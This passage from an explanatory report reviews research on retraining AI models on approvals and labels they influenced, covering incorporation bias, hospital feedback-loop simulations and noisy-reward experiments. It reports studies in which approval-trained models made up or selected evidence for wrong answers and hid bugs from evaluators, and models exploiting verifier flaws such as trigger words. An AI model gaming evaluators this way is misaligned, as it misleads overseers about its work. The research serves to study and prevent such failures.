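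An invented example with similar numbers shows where such a rise can come from. Suppose a model gives the tag "mistrust" to 30 quotes. People working alone give it to 20, and 12 quotes are on both lists, so F1 = 24 ÷ 50 = 0.48. Another group sees the model's suggestions first. They accept the 12 shared tags and 11 of the model's other 18. They also miss 3 of the 8 quotes that only the first group tagged, because no suggestion draws their attention to those quotes. Their list has 12 + 11 + 5 = 28 quotes, of which 23 are also on the model's list, so F1 rises to 46 ÷ 58 = 0.79 although the model's 30 tags haven't changed.

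Medical researchers call this incorporation bias, which occurs when they judge a test against a diagnosis based partly on that test's result. If doctors look at a new scan before deciding who is ill, its results will match their decisions more often than they should.

Approval signals are an extreme case because the approved output can become the reference answer. The code-completion method at Tencent Cloud, described earlier, trains on whatever code is left where the assistant made its suggestion. Suppose a developer set aside some of those examples to test the next model, and the faulty sales function was among them. A model that again left out the last day would match the reference answer and score higher than a model that correctly included it.

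### Checking only the rejections

A related problem, partial verification bias, arises when a developer has independent labels for some outputs but chooses those outputs badly. For example, doctors may biopsy only patients whose scan looked suspicious. They then never discover the cancers that the scan missed, so the scan seems to catch nearly everything.

In the earlier example, an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and users check 10% of its outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, 1,000 are wrong. Users reject 80 of those, along with 45 correct ones. If the developer pays experts to examine only the 125 rejections, they will confirm 80 errors, all of which users caught. Users will then appear to have caught every error, when they actually caught 8%. Examining a random 100 of the approved outputs would reveal about nine more errors, but a team with a limited budget might well spend it on the outputs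 that users rejected.

Checking only the cases where a person and a model disagree can have a similar effect. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labeled texts for what they reveal about the speaker, such as being vegetarian. The researchers later had people re-label a set of texts that focused on disagreements, and showed them the model's output only after they had given a first answer. By the new labels, the original annotators were usually right when they assigned an attribute, but for many attributes they had missed about half of the cases, some of which the model had found.

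People working alone also make mistakes, and a model can help correct them. But the texts in that set were included largely because people and the model had disagreed about them, so the rate of missed cases may be higher there than in the whole collection. The set would also have left out most of the mistakes that people and the model both made.

Independent labels can also be unreliable for reasons unrelated to the model. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the most inconsistent annotators from datasets of human judgments flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so averaging more people's judgments would not simply cancel it out. On questions of taste or values, approved labels that differ from independent ones are therefore not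 necessarily wrong. The sales total is an easier case because anyone can add up the sales.

### Errors in a confident tone

The style of an answer can also hide its errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several language models to answer in either a cautious or an assertive tone. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up, marked which answers contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

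| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers were the most accurate according to the crowdworkers' labels but the least accurate according to the researchers' own check. The order of the styles is reversed between the two columns, as in the earlier example of the careful and fluent styles.

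The researchers' percentages imply samples of only about 50 to 60 answers per tone, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large for that. The researchers also admit that their own labels weren't strictly unbiased. If every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught at most about one in eleven errors in the assertive answers and a little over half of those in the cautious ones. The study's results can't separate v from d, since a confident tone might discourage people from looking a fact up or persuade them to dismiss what they find.

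The models that Hosking and colleagues tested are long out of date. In a later experiment, Wen and colleagues trained models to win approval, using reinforcement learning with rewards based on human judgments or on an imitation of how people check code. They then asked people to judge the models' answers and compared those judgments with independent answers. In the two versions of the reading task, the training raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved from the 41% and 47% mentioned earlier to 65% and 70%. In a programming task, the share rose by about 18 percentage points. The training hardly improved the models' performance on the tasks.

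The trained models had learned to make up or select evidence for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for, but still failed more demanding tests. So training on approval can lower d even if people check as carefully as before, because the remaining errors are harder for people to spot. Wen and colleagues did not vary tone on its own, so their results don't show how much of this came from confident wording.

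### Swapped preferences

Some developers collect choices between two answers instead of approvals. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people would notice if a computer attributed the wrong choice to them. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of these comparisons, they saw the answer they had rejected, presented as their choice, and had to explain why they had picked it. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

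The 91% figure doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swap happened after the choice and an ordinary product would have recorded the original click. Participants also couldn't see the other answer at that point, so they had to rely on memory. In about a third of the swaps, their explanation fitted the answer they had originally picked, which suggests that they still preferred it but didn't object to what the page showed. In about a fifth, they praised something found only in the answer that replaced it.

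The result is more relevant to corrections, because a developer who asked users to confirm their earlier choices would probably catch few recording mistakes. The result also casts some doubt on how strong the original preferences were. Participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 preference pairs after reversing some of the labels. The reversals were artificial and did not come from the 50 participants. With 10% of labels reversed at random, the smaller of two models became only 0.9 percentage points less accurate at predicting the preferred answer. With 30% reversed, it lost 4.5 points. But the difference between its scores for preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were reversed. For the larger model,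 the difference halved at about 33%.

Label errors concentrated in difficult cases can do much more damage than the same number spread evenly. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels at random, the smaller model ranked about 20% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart, it ranked about 40% differently. These errors were not copies of a model's own mistakes, though, so the experiment doesn't show what model-correlated label noise would do.

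Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers. The reward model trained with half the labels reversed, which left them with no information, chose no better than chance. Its scores for the chosen answers still rose as the number of options grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen what looked like steady improvement. Wu could see the problem by scoring the chosen answers with another reward model, trained on the unaltered labels. A developer whose labels all come from the same users may have no such model for comparison.

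### From annotators to users

Most of these studies compare people who saw the model's answer with people who didn't. This measures how much a suggestion influences people at one moment, but it can't show whether the influence grows after a long run of correct answers.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether early experience affects how many errors people miss later. They asked 2,784 people to verify figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. The two groups did not differ meaningfully in how many errors they missed in the next seven figures.

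That seems to conflict with the Berlin experiment, in which a single early failure made students much more careful. One possible reason is that Beck's participants did not always know that the early figures were wrong. An unnoticed error can't make people more careful, and participants caught only 31% of the later errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Beck and colleagues suggest instead that people may already have had firm opinions about AI, or may have considered each figure separately. Three examples are also a short history compared with months of using an assistant.

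Participants sped up, from an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three figures to 48 seconds on each of the others. But everyone started with the same three tables, and people get quicker as they learn a task, so this isn't good evidence that they were checking less.

Paid annotators also differ from users in ways that could make their labels better or worse. Their job is to look for mistakes, whereas a programmer wants a working function and may read the code only if something seems off. But the programmer knows what the function is for and may see the consequences if it is wrong. An annotator labeling a stranger's conversation about vaccines doesn't know why the person asked and won't see what happens if the answer is wrong.

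Rejecting an output can also take more effort than approving it. When Beck and colleagues required people to correct each figure they marked as wrong, people marked fewer. They missed more real errors but also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. A programmer who rejects a suggestion usually has to write the code or ask again, so the extra effort should lead to more false approvals there too.

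The number of errors in approved labels also depends on who approves them. In this experiment, people who liked AI accepted more wrong figures than people who were skeptical of it. People who use AI products every day probably like AI more than the average person does. If so, more of their approvals would be wrong than a representative group's, even before any decline in checking.

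## Simulations of models retrained on labels they influenced

Comparing labels can show that people copy a model's mistakes, but not what happens when a developer trains the next model on them. Researchers have studied this step, the fourth claim in the chain, mainly through simulation. They start with records whose correct answers they know, train a model on some of them, let the model's mistakes overwrite answers in the rest, and retrain it on the altered records. Because they keep the correct answers, they can measure whether retraining amplifies the errors and by how much, unlike a company that has only its users' approvals.

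### False alarms that come true

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. Their models use the first 48 hours of measurements to predict which patients will die. The researchers worried about cases where a model wrongly predicts death for a patient who would survive with treatment. A doctor who believes the prediction may switch the patient to palliative care, which aims at comfort instead of a cure. The patient then dies, and the false alarm looks like a correct prediction in the records. The opposite mistake doesn't change the recorded outcome, because a patient who would die despite treatment still dies if the model predicts survival.

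The simulation works as follows:

1. Train a model on the earliest data. Set its threshold, the risk score above which it predicts death, so that it raises false alarms for a chosen share of survivors (20% in the main experiments).
2. Let the model predict the outcomes of a new batch of patients.
3. Change the recorded outcome of each false alarm to "died" with a probability equal to the clinicians' trust in the model. Leave all other outcomes alone.
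4. Retrain the model, and reset the threshold so that the false-alarm rate is again 20% according to the records.
5. Test the model on patients with unaltered outcomes, then go back to step 2.

Trust has the same role here as 1 − vd, the probability that a user approves a wrong output, had in the earlier algebra. For example, a trust of 0.9 corresponds to users who check one output in eight and notice 80% of the errors in the outputs they check.

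When the simulated clinicians trusted the model blindly (a trust of 1), its false-alarm rate kept growing as the researchers retrained it. Constant trust between 0.5 and 0.9 slowed the growth for both model types tested, XGBoost and random forest, which each combine many decision trees. Changing how often the clinicians raised false alarms of their own made little difference.

### Trust that follows the error rate

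Adam and colleagues also simulated clinicians who trust the model less as it gets worse, with trust equal to 1 minus the false-alarm rate. If a model raises false alarms for 20% of survivors, for example, trust is 0.8. In theory, this rule limits the damage, because the share of survivors whose records change is the false-alarm rate times trust, which can never exceed 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

The clinicians need to know the model's false-alarm rate, but they can't get it from the new records. Under blind trust, every false alarm ends in a recorded death, so the model appears never to raise one. A programmer who counts every unrejected output as a success has the same problem. The researchers therefore based the clinicians' trust on the false-alarm rate among the original training patients, whose recorded outcomes were still accurate.

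This slowed the growth in false alarms for XGBoost but not for the random forest, because their thresholds changed differently. As corrupted records accumulated, the random forest needed a rapidly rising threshold to keep its recorded false-alarm rate at 20%. The higher threshold meant fewer false alarms among the original patients, so trust rose even though the model was getting worse on new ones. XGBoost's threshold stayed fairly steady, so its decline was visible in the original patients and trust fell.

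The random forest result is the closest this simulation comes to complacency, since good results on old cases made the clinicians trust the model more. A developer could have the same effect by reassuring users with an old benchmark.

### Why a ranking measure missed the problem

A common measure of models that predict patient deaths is AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. With logistic regression, a simple linear model, AUC stayed stable over repeated updates while false alarms kept increasing.

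For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die anyway and 900 would survive, and the model raises false alarms for 180 of the survivors, or 20%. Under blind trust, the records then show only 720 survivors. To get a 20% false-alarm rate on these records, the developer lowers the threshold until the model flags 144 of the 720. The model now flags 180 + 144 = 324 of the 900 true survivors, or 36%. If the developer repeats this with a new batch and uses only the newest records, the rate rises to 49%. The model can rank the patients in the same order throughout, so AUC needn't change.

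False alarms grew even faster when the researchers left the threshold fixed, so resetting it is not the only cause. The problem sometimes shows in AUC too. When they retrained a random forest each year, its AUC fell below that of a model they had never updated. The updated model performed better when predictions did not affect the labels.

### Two ways to halve the errors

The same team returned to the problem in Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. They added two public datasets, one for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and one for predicting credit risk. The rule for labels is nearly the same as before:

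- If the true label is 1, the recorded label is 1.
- If the true label is 0 and the model predicts 1, the recorded label is 1 with probability p.
- Otherwise, the recorded label is 0.

Most of the experiments set p to 1, which corresponds to users who never catch an error, so every false alarm becomes a wrong label. The researchers call this a worst case.

One experiment on the intensive-care data varied p, the probability that a false alarm became a wrong label. In one version, the model raised false alarms for 20% of survivors and p was 0.5, as if someone had corrected half of the false alarms at random. In the other, a higher threshold cut false alarms to 10% of survivors and p was 1, so none were corrected. In both versions, about 10% of survivors had wrong labels at first, but the model with random corrections deteriorated much less.

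Adam and colleagues point out that a higher threshold removes only the borderline false alarms. The most confident ones remain, and when p is 1, the records contain no survivors among the patients the model flags, so J, in the report's terms, is zero for these cases. Random correction keeps half of the survivors correctly labeled even among the patients with the highest risk scores, so J is 0.5.

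Cursor's Tab, a coding assistant, leaves out suggestions that users would probably reject, which works like a higher threshold. If the simulation's results hold for coding assistants, checking a random half of all suggestions would improve the labels more than hiding the doubtful half of the wrong suggestions. But real users don't catch errors at random, so some kinds of error could still get through nearly every time.

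### Flexible models and discarded data

The 2022 experiments also compared five models, from logistic regression to a neural network with four hidden layers. With accurate labels, the largest network beat logistic regression given enough data. With an initial false-alarm rate of 20% and p = 1, it deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because it was flexible enough to learn the wrong labels. At an initial rate of 10%, model size made no clear difference. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to limit overfitting, substantially reduced the damage.

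Extrapolating from this to language models would be risky. The largest network had about 460,000 weights, and language models have billions, but they also train on far more data and start with a great deal of knowledge from other sources.

Keeping old, clean data matters more than how often the developer retrains. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 accurate records and then collects two batches of 1,000, each with 180 wrong labels. If they keep everything, 9% of the labels are wrong after the first batch and 12% after the second. If they train only on the latest 1,000 records, 18% are wrong each time, even before counting the errors the worse model adds to the next batch.

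The experimental results match this arithmetic. When the researchers kept all the data, retraining after every 500 cases was no worse than retraining after every 2,500. When they discarded the oldest cases, retraining more often did much more harm, mostly after the original clean data was gone. In the 2020 paper, training on only the past year's data was also among the worst methods, although an earlier study had recommended it as the quickest way to adapt to changes in the hospital's records.

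Cursor's frequent updates, which require feedback on the current version of the model, look more like the second method. The comparison is loose, because Cursor doesn't retrain its model from scratch each time.

### Label errors that agree with the model

Developers can try to find wrong labels and remove them before training. Adam and colleagues tested three ways of doing this, first on random errors and then on errors made by the model:

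- Remove the flagged cases about which the model was least confident.
- Train with and without a case, and remove the case if leaving it out improves results on a trusted set of examples.
- Estimate each case's average contribution to performance across many possible training sets, a method called Data Shapley.

On the income data, all three methods found random errors better than chance would. They did much worse on the model's own errors, though the confidence method did best. On the credit data, none of them found the model's errors better than chance, but this is limited evidence because two of the three also did no better than chance on random errors there. The tests were also small, using 200 new cases and a logistic regression model, and they excluded the intensive-care data because the computation would have taken too long.

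Still, there is good reason to expect the difference. Suppose a model gives one person a 5% chance of a high income and another a 90% chance, and both are wrongly labeled "high". The usual training loss is 3.0 for the first person and 0.1 for the second. Only the first label looks suspicious, because it contradicts what the model has learned from similar people. A trusted set of examples should help in principle, but removing one wrong label changes little if many others teach the model the same mistake.

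Detection methods have improved since. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes one that needs only the trained model and its training examples. On a well-known image dataset with many mistakes by human annotators, the method separates wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for methods based on loss and similar measures. But people labeling images don't copy the mistakes of the model being inspected, so we can't infer from this result how well the method would find false approvals.

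### Dropping the cases the model flagged

In both papers, the most effective remedy was to exclude from retraining every new case the model had flagged as positive, whether or not the label was right. In the 2020 experiments, this did nearly as well as a hypothetical method that removed all the corrupted cases and no others. In the 2022 paper, it beat two more sophisticated methods on the intensive-care data, one that weighted cases differently and one that adjusted for the known false-alarm rate.

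Some of the benefit may come from something other than removing wrong labels. On the intensive-care data, dropping flagged cases improved AUC even when the predictions had not influenced the outcomes.

The remedy is also hard to apply to approvals. A hospital model raises no alarm for most patients, so many cases remain that it did not influence. An AI assistant, however, produces an output for almost every request, so a developer who dropped every approved output would have only rejections left. The nearest equivalent would be to keep a set of tasks that people completed without the assistant.

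### Changed outcomes and wrong records

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on such feedback, distinguishes loops in which predictions affect the training data from loops in which they also change the outcome. In the hospital example, the prediction changes the outcome. The patient dies, so the record is accurate, and nobody can look up what would have happened with treatment. A false approval only puts a false statement in the record, where someone can still find it later, so it should be easier to correct than the hospital's false alarms.

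The difference matters less for training, because the simulation only changes a 0 to a 1 in a table. The analogy with approvals is quite close in the income experiments. Predicting that someone earns more than $50,000 doesn't raise their income, so the changed label is wrong.

In other ways, the simulations are further from AI products. They use models that answer yes or no, whereas a coding assistant can be wrong in many ways. They also leave out the first claim in the chain, since no simulated clinician becomes careless after a run of correct predictions. Trust is either constant or tied to a measured error rate. In *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, Banihashem, Collina and colleagues do model users who adapt their behavior to an AI that learns from them. They find that retraining can go wrong even if the users and the AI have the same goals.

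Unlike the evidence from deployed products, the Adam papers include a comparison with accurate labels. They show that label errors introduced by a model can make it deteriorate when accurate labels would have improved it. But they don't compare this damage with that from an equal number of random errors, so they can't show how much worse it is for the errors to agree with the model.

### When the loop settles down

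Retraining a model on its own outputs doesn't always make its errors keep growing. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models that receive new human labels and new model-made labels in every round. The human labels cover every kind of input, so they keep correcting the model, whereas in Adam and colleagues' worst case the records never show that a false alarm was wrong.

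Taori and Hashimoto track a bias, meaning any measurable tendency, such as the share of images that a model labels as dogs. Suppose each round of training adds at most δ to the bias already in the data, and a share s of the new labels comes from the model. In the long run, the training data inherit at most s times the model's bias, B. The bias can therefore grow no further than the point where

B = δ + sB, which gives B = δ ÷ (1 − s)

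The limit is 2δ if half of the new labels come from the model, and 5δ if 80% do. The proof assumes that the inputs stay the same and that δ doesn't grow with the dataset.

We can apply this roughly to approvals by treating unchecked outputs as model-made labels and checked ones as human labels. If users choose what to check at random and correct every error they see, 1 − s equals v. The limit is then 1.25δ when users check 80% of outputs and 10δ when they check 10%. These are upper bounds, so the actual figures could be lower, but the bounds would rise if users missed errors. A company also needs to know which labels belong in which group. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers watermarked machine translations to avoid training on them. An approval log records which outputs came from the model, but usually not which ones a person checked.

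The result also requires δ to be small, which is more likely if the model reproduces the proportions in its training data. Suppose two-thirds of the people in a set of indistinguishable photos are nurses and one-third are doctors. A model that always gives the most likely answer labels everyone a nurse, and the next dataset has too many nurses. A model that randomly labels two-thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors keeps the proportions stable, but it is right only 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the first model. People who use an assistant generally want its best answer.

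In the experiments, the size of δ made a large difference. An image classifier trained on data with 50% dogs had a small δ. After 90 rounds in which 80% of the new labels came from the model, the share of images it labeled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Its overall accuracy had improved by 1.6% because the dataset had grown tenfold, and it improved by 2.4% when 50% of the new labels came from the model. Retraining on a model's own labels can therefore be better than not retraining, although more human labels would have been better still.

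A second model labeled the people in pictures of various activities. In the categories that Taori and Hashimoto examined, about 70% of the people were women, but the initial version of the model labeled 90% as women. After 16 rounds of retraining, it labeled 97% as women when 80% of the labels were model-made, and 95% when half were. The extra human labels hardly helped because the model exaggerated the pattern so much in each round.

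Taori and Hashimoto left out a central feature of approvals, people's choice of which outputs to keep. Even careless users reject some errors, which should slow the loop. But if users preferred the fluent style in the earlier example, their choices could speed it up.

Without enough human correction, a model can also seem to improve as it gets worse. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) models a feedback loop in which the gap between predictions and recorded answers can shrink toward zero when users use predictions heavily and follow them closely. A developer who measured errors against those recorded answers would think the model was almost perfect.

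### Retraining models already in use

Evidence from deployed systems is scarce. Adam and colleagues cite an after-the-fact analysis of Zestimate, the house-price model on the real-estate website Zillow. The analysis found that the model amplified pricing errors, particularly by inflating prices after an overestimate.

Hospital studies mostly concern a different loop, in which the model's correct predictions corrupt the labels. A model warns that a patient will deteriorate, doctors act, and the patient recovers, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. Adam and colleagues exclude this from error amplification because the model was right. In approval data, it is closer to a false rejection, as when an assistant warns of a bug, the programmer prevents it, and the log contains a warning about a bug that never appeared. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) prove in *Model updating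 after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that repeated retraining in such cases can make risk scores swing between two values.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used data on 130,000 patients to simulate retraining a model on outcomes it had influenced. In one scenario, doctors prevented the deaths of just 5% of the patients whom the model correctly predicted would die. After a single retraining, AUC was 0.74 instead of 0.82, and the model correctly left 27% of survivors unflagged instead of 44%. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients correctly predicted to survive, to represent neglect, so averted deaths may not explain the whole decline.

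*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, by Colacci, Adam and colleagues, comes closer to real conditions. It examines CHARTwatch, which St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used since 2020 to predict when patients will deteriorate. The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, which suggests they did not trust the model blindly.

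The team then used what they had observed to simulate retraining. Each retraining changed AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time. Removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome seemed to help. These effects were much milder than those Vaid and colleagues found, though the two studies used different models and patients. The retraining was simulated and concerned correct alerts that prevented harm, so we can't infer from it how quickly false approvals would damage a model.

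A developer can avoid all these loops by never retraining, but the model then goes out of date. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compares a model retrained every week with one left unchanged, in a simulation on several years of real hospital data. The average gap between predicted and actual admission rates was 3.1 percentage points for the retrained model and 5.2 for the unchanged one.

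## Training experiments with random and model-aligned errors

The hospital simulations left open whether a model's own label errors do more harm than the same number of random ones. Experiments on language models come closer to answering that. In most of them, researchers train a model on mathematics or coding problems, and a program (the verifier) rewards each answer that matches an answer key or passes a set of tests. Researchers can deliberately add errors to these rewards and compare the resulting model with one trained on accurate rewards. The verifier takes the place of the user who approves or rejects an output, so these experiments test the fourth claim in the chain, that false approvals make the next model worse, but they involve no real users.

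### Eight answers to one question

A popular training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times, often eight. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The method then works out each answer's advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

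Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose three of the eight answers are correct and the verifier makes no mistakes. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77. If the verifier also rewards one of the five wrong answers, that answer and the three correct ones each get +1, and the other four get −1. Training still favors correct answers overall, though less strongly.

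The same mistake does more damage on a question the model can't yet answer. If all eight answers are wrong and the verifier rewards one of them, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, more than any correct answer got in the first case. With an accurate verifier, all eight rewards would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing. If seven answers are correct and the verifier wrongly rewards the eighth, every reward is 1, every advantage is 0, and the model only misses a chance to unlearn the mistake. False approvals are most common on questions the model often gets wrong, where each one also has the strongest effect.

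A user normally sees one answer instead of eight, so a developer can't apply this method directly to approvals but could train a reward model on them and use it to score the eight answers.

### How many random errors a model can tolerate

Random errors often do little harm. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It scored 4.8% on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, before training and 75.9% after training with accurate rewards. When the researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers earned a 1 and correct ones a 0, the model still reached 72.0%.

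Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain why this can happen with GRPO. Flipping every reward in a group reverses every advantage. If each group has a probability p of being flipped, then on average

training signal = (1 − 2p) × signal from accurate rewards

At p = 0.4, the signal is a fifth as strong, but it still favors correct answers. At p = 0.5, it averages out to zero. Lv and colleagues used a different training method, but their model also failed to learn when they flipped half of the rewards.

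In their own experiments, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, another small model, on 374 short Python problems. With accurate tests, its average score late in training was 0.890 out of 1. Flipping up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than 0.01, and flipping 30% lowered it by about 0.02. The true losses could be larger, since the confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018.

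One exception is Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, which collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards. The effect also depends on whether errors affect whole groups or single answers. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of groups, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.891, compared with 0.864 when they flipped 10% of individual answers. A group flip preserves or reverses the ranking of the answers, while individual flips scramble it. Errors in user approvals are more like individual flips, because one careless click doesn't change anyone else's. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, though the training setup may have caused part of that loss.

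### What J predicts

Rad and colleagues tested their theory that the sign of informativeness (J) decides whether a model learns. They trained a small model on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight answers per problem and independent errors in the rewards. The model solved about 13% of a separate set of problems before training and 20.8% after training with accurate rewards. With J = 0 it hardly improved, and with J = −0.1 it solved only 0.16% after training.

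In the earlier algebra, users who check 40% of outputs approve 68% of wrong outputs and reject 2% of correct ones, so J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues trained a model with a verifier that had similar error rates and the same J. It approved 70% of wrong answers and rejected no correct ones. The model reached 14.6%, improving less than a quarter as much as it did with accurate rewards. When the verifier instead rejected 70% of correct answers and approved no wrong ones, J was still 0.3 but the model reached 16.0%. False approvals therefore seem to harm training somewhat more than false rejections.

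Their theory predicts that a model with a low but positive J eventually catches up if it trains for long enough. The experiment can't confirm this, because each run stopped after 1,410 steps. The prediction doesn't hold if the developer adds a penalty for moving too far from the original model, as many do. Training then settles at a point that depends on J, so more steps don't close the gap.

These results fit the earlier conclusion that, if users skip checks at random, the main cost is having to collect more data.

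### Answer keys that contain the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied errors that agree with the model. They took mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had answered incorrectly and used its wrong answers as the labels. They found that at least 16% of these supposedly wrong answers were correct, often because the problem had several valid answers and the original answer key listed only one. Removing them left 12,769 problems with wrong labels. Earlier researchers had used the uncorrected data and concluded that models could learn well even when every label was wrong.

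Average accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew, dropping by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The model trained on entirely wrong labels did about as well as one rewarded just for putting its final answer in the required box, so it had apparently learned little besides the format.

The model trained on its own mistakes earned 149% more reward than the one trained on accurate labels, because it already tended to give the answers its labels marked as correct. A developer who looked only at the reward would have thought it was learning much faster. Its answers also became shorter and less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. When the model was given several attempts at each problem, its score was up to 6.1 points lower than before training.

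It is less clear that these errors are worse than random ones. With half the labels wrong, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by a little over 3 points in Zhu and Kang's experiment, compared with 3.9 points in Lv and colleagues' experiment with 40% of rewards flipped. The models and methods differ, but the losses are much closer than the two teams' opposite conclusions would suggest. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as the answer key, the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. Completely random labels can therefore do more harm than the model's own mistakes, at least when no correct labels remain.

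A wrong answer key makes the verifier reject every correct answer, whereas a user who carelessly approves the faulty sales function would probably have approved a correct one too. In reinforcement learning, false approvals should therefore be less harmful than wrong keys if both occur at the same rate. But a developer who trains a model to imitate approved outputs is effectively using the faulty function as the answer key.

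Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes made by people. They checked 600 examples from a dataset that pairs ordinary questions with database queries, and corrected the 62% that had errors. Five models, from 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original labels than when trained on the corrected ones. This shows that human mistakes can harm much larger models, but the experiment didn't test what happens when people approve a model's mistakes, because people had written these labels themselves.

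### Wrong labels the model never produces

In this kind of training, a wrong label can mislead the model only if the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such labels active. A label is inactive if the model never gives that answer. All of the model's answers then get a reward of 0, so the question wastes computing time without teaching the model anything false.

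Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of wrong labels. Inactive wrong labels were strings that the model was very unlikely to write, and active ones were wrong answers that it had just given during training. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests and on three tests of science and general knowledge. Before training, the model scored 24.8 on mathematics and 27.7 on the other subjects.

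| Wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Active labels did more harm in every comparison, but the gap in mathematics was only 0.6 points when 50% of labels were wrong, compared with 14.5 points at 90%. The smaller gaps could be due to chance. With 4,000 problems and 50% wrong labels, the gap was 2.7 points in mathematics and 4.4 in the other subjects. At 90%, the model trained on active labels did worse than before training, while the one trained on inactive labels still did much better than before.

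This experiment comes closest to the comparison missing from the hospital simulations, because it keeps the error rate the same and changes only the kind of wrong label. It supports the view that errors the model already makes are worse than random ones, but in mathematics the difference is modest at most error rates.

The model could withstand so many active errors partly because, as Yang and colleagues explain, methods it learned on correctly labeled questions also helped it with the mislabeled ones. In the run with 50% active labels, its most common answer was soon right for more than 60% of both the mislabeled and the correctly labeled questions.

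That explanation assumes that the two sets of problems are similar. The researchers chose which labels to corrupt, whereas users' mistakes may cluster in one kind of task. If nearly every approval of a date-range function is careless, the model has few accurate labels showing how to handle the last day of the range.

A false approval is always active when the user gives it, since the model has just produced the output. It may become inactive if a company keeps it for years, because a newer model may no longer make that mistake. The old label would then do little harm in this kind of training.

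### Errors the model can learn to trigger

The largest losses come from errors that a model can trigger by changing how it answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers. They started with an accurate verifier and gave it one flaw at a time, such as rewarding any answer that contained a certain word. The table shows how often each trained model gave the right answer on its first attempt. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was right 21% of the time and OLMo3-7B 16%.

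| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rewards wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Rewards every answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Rewards every answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

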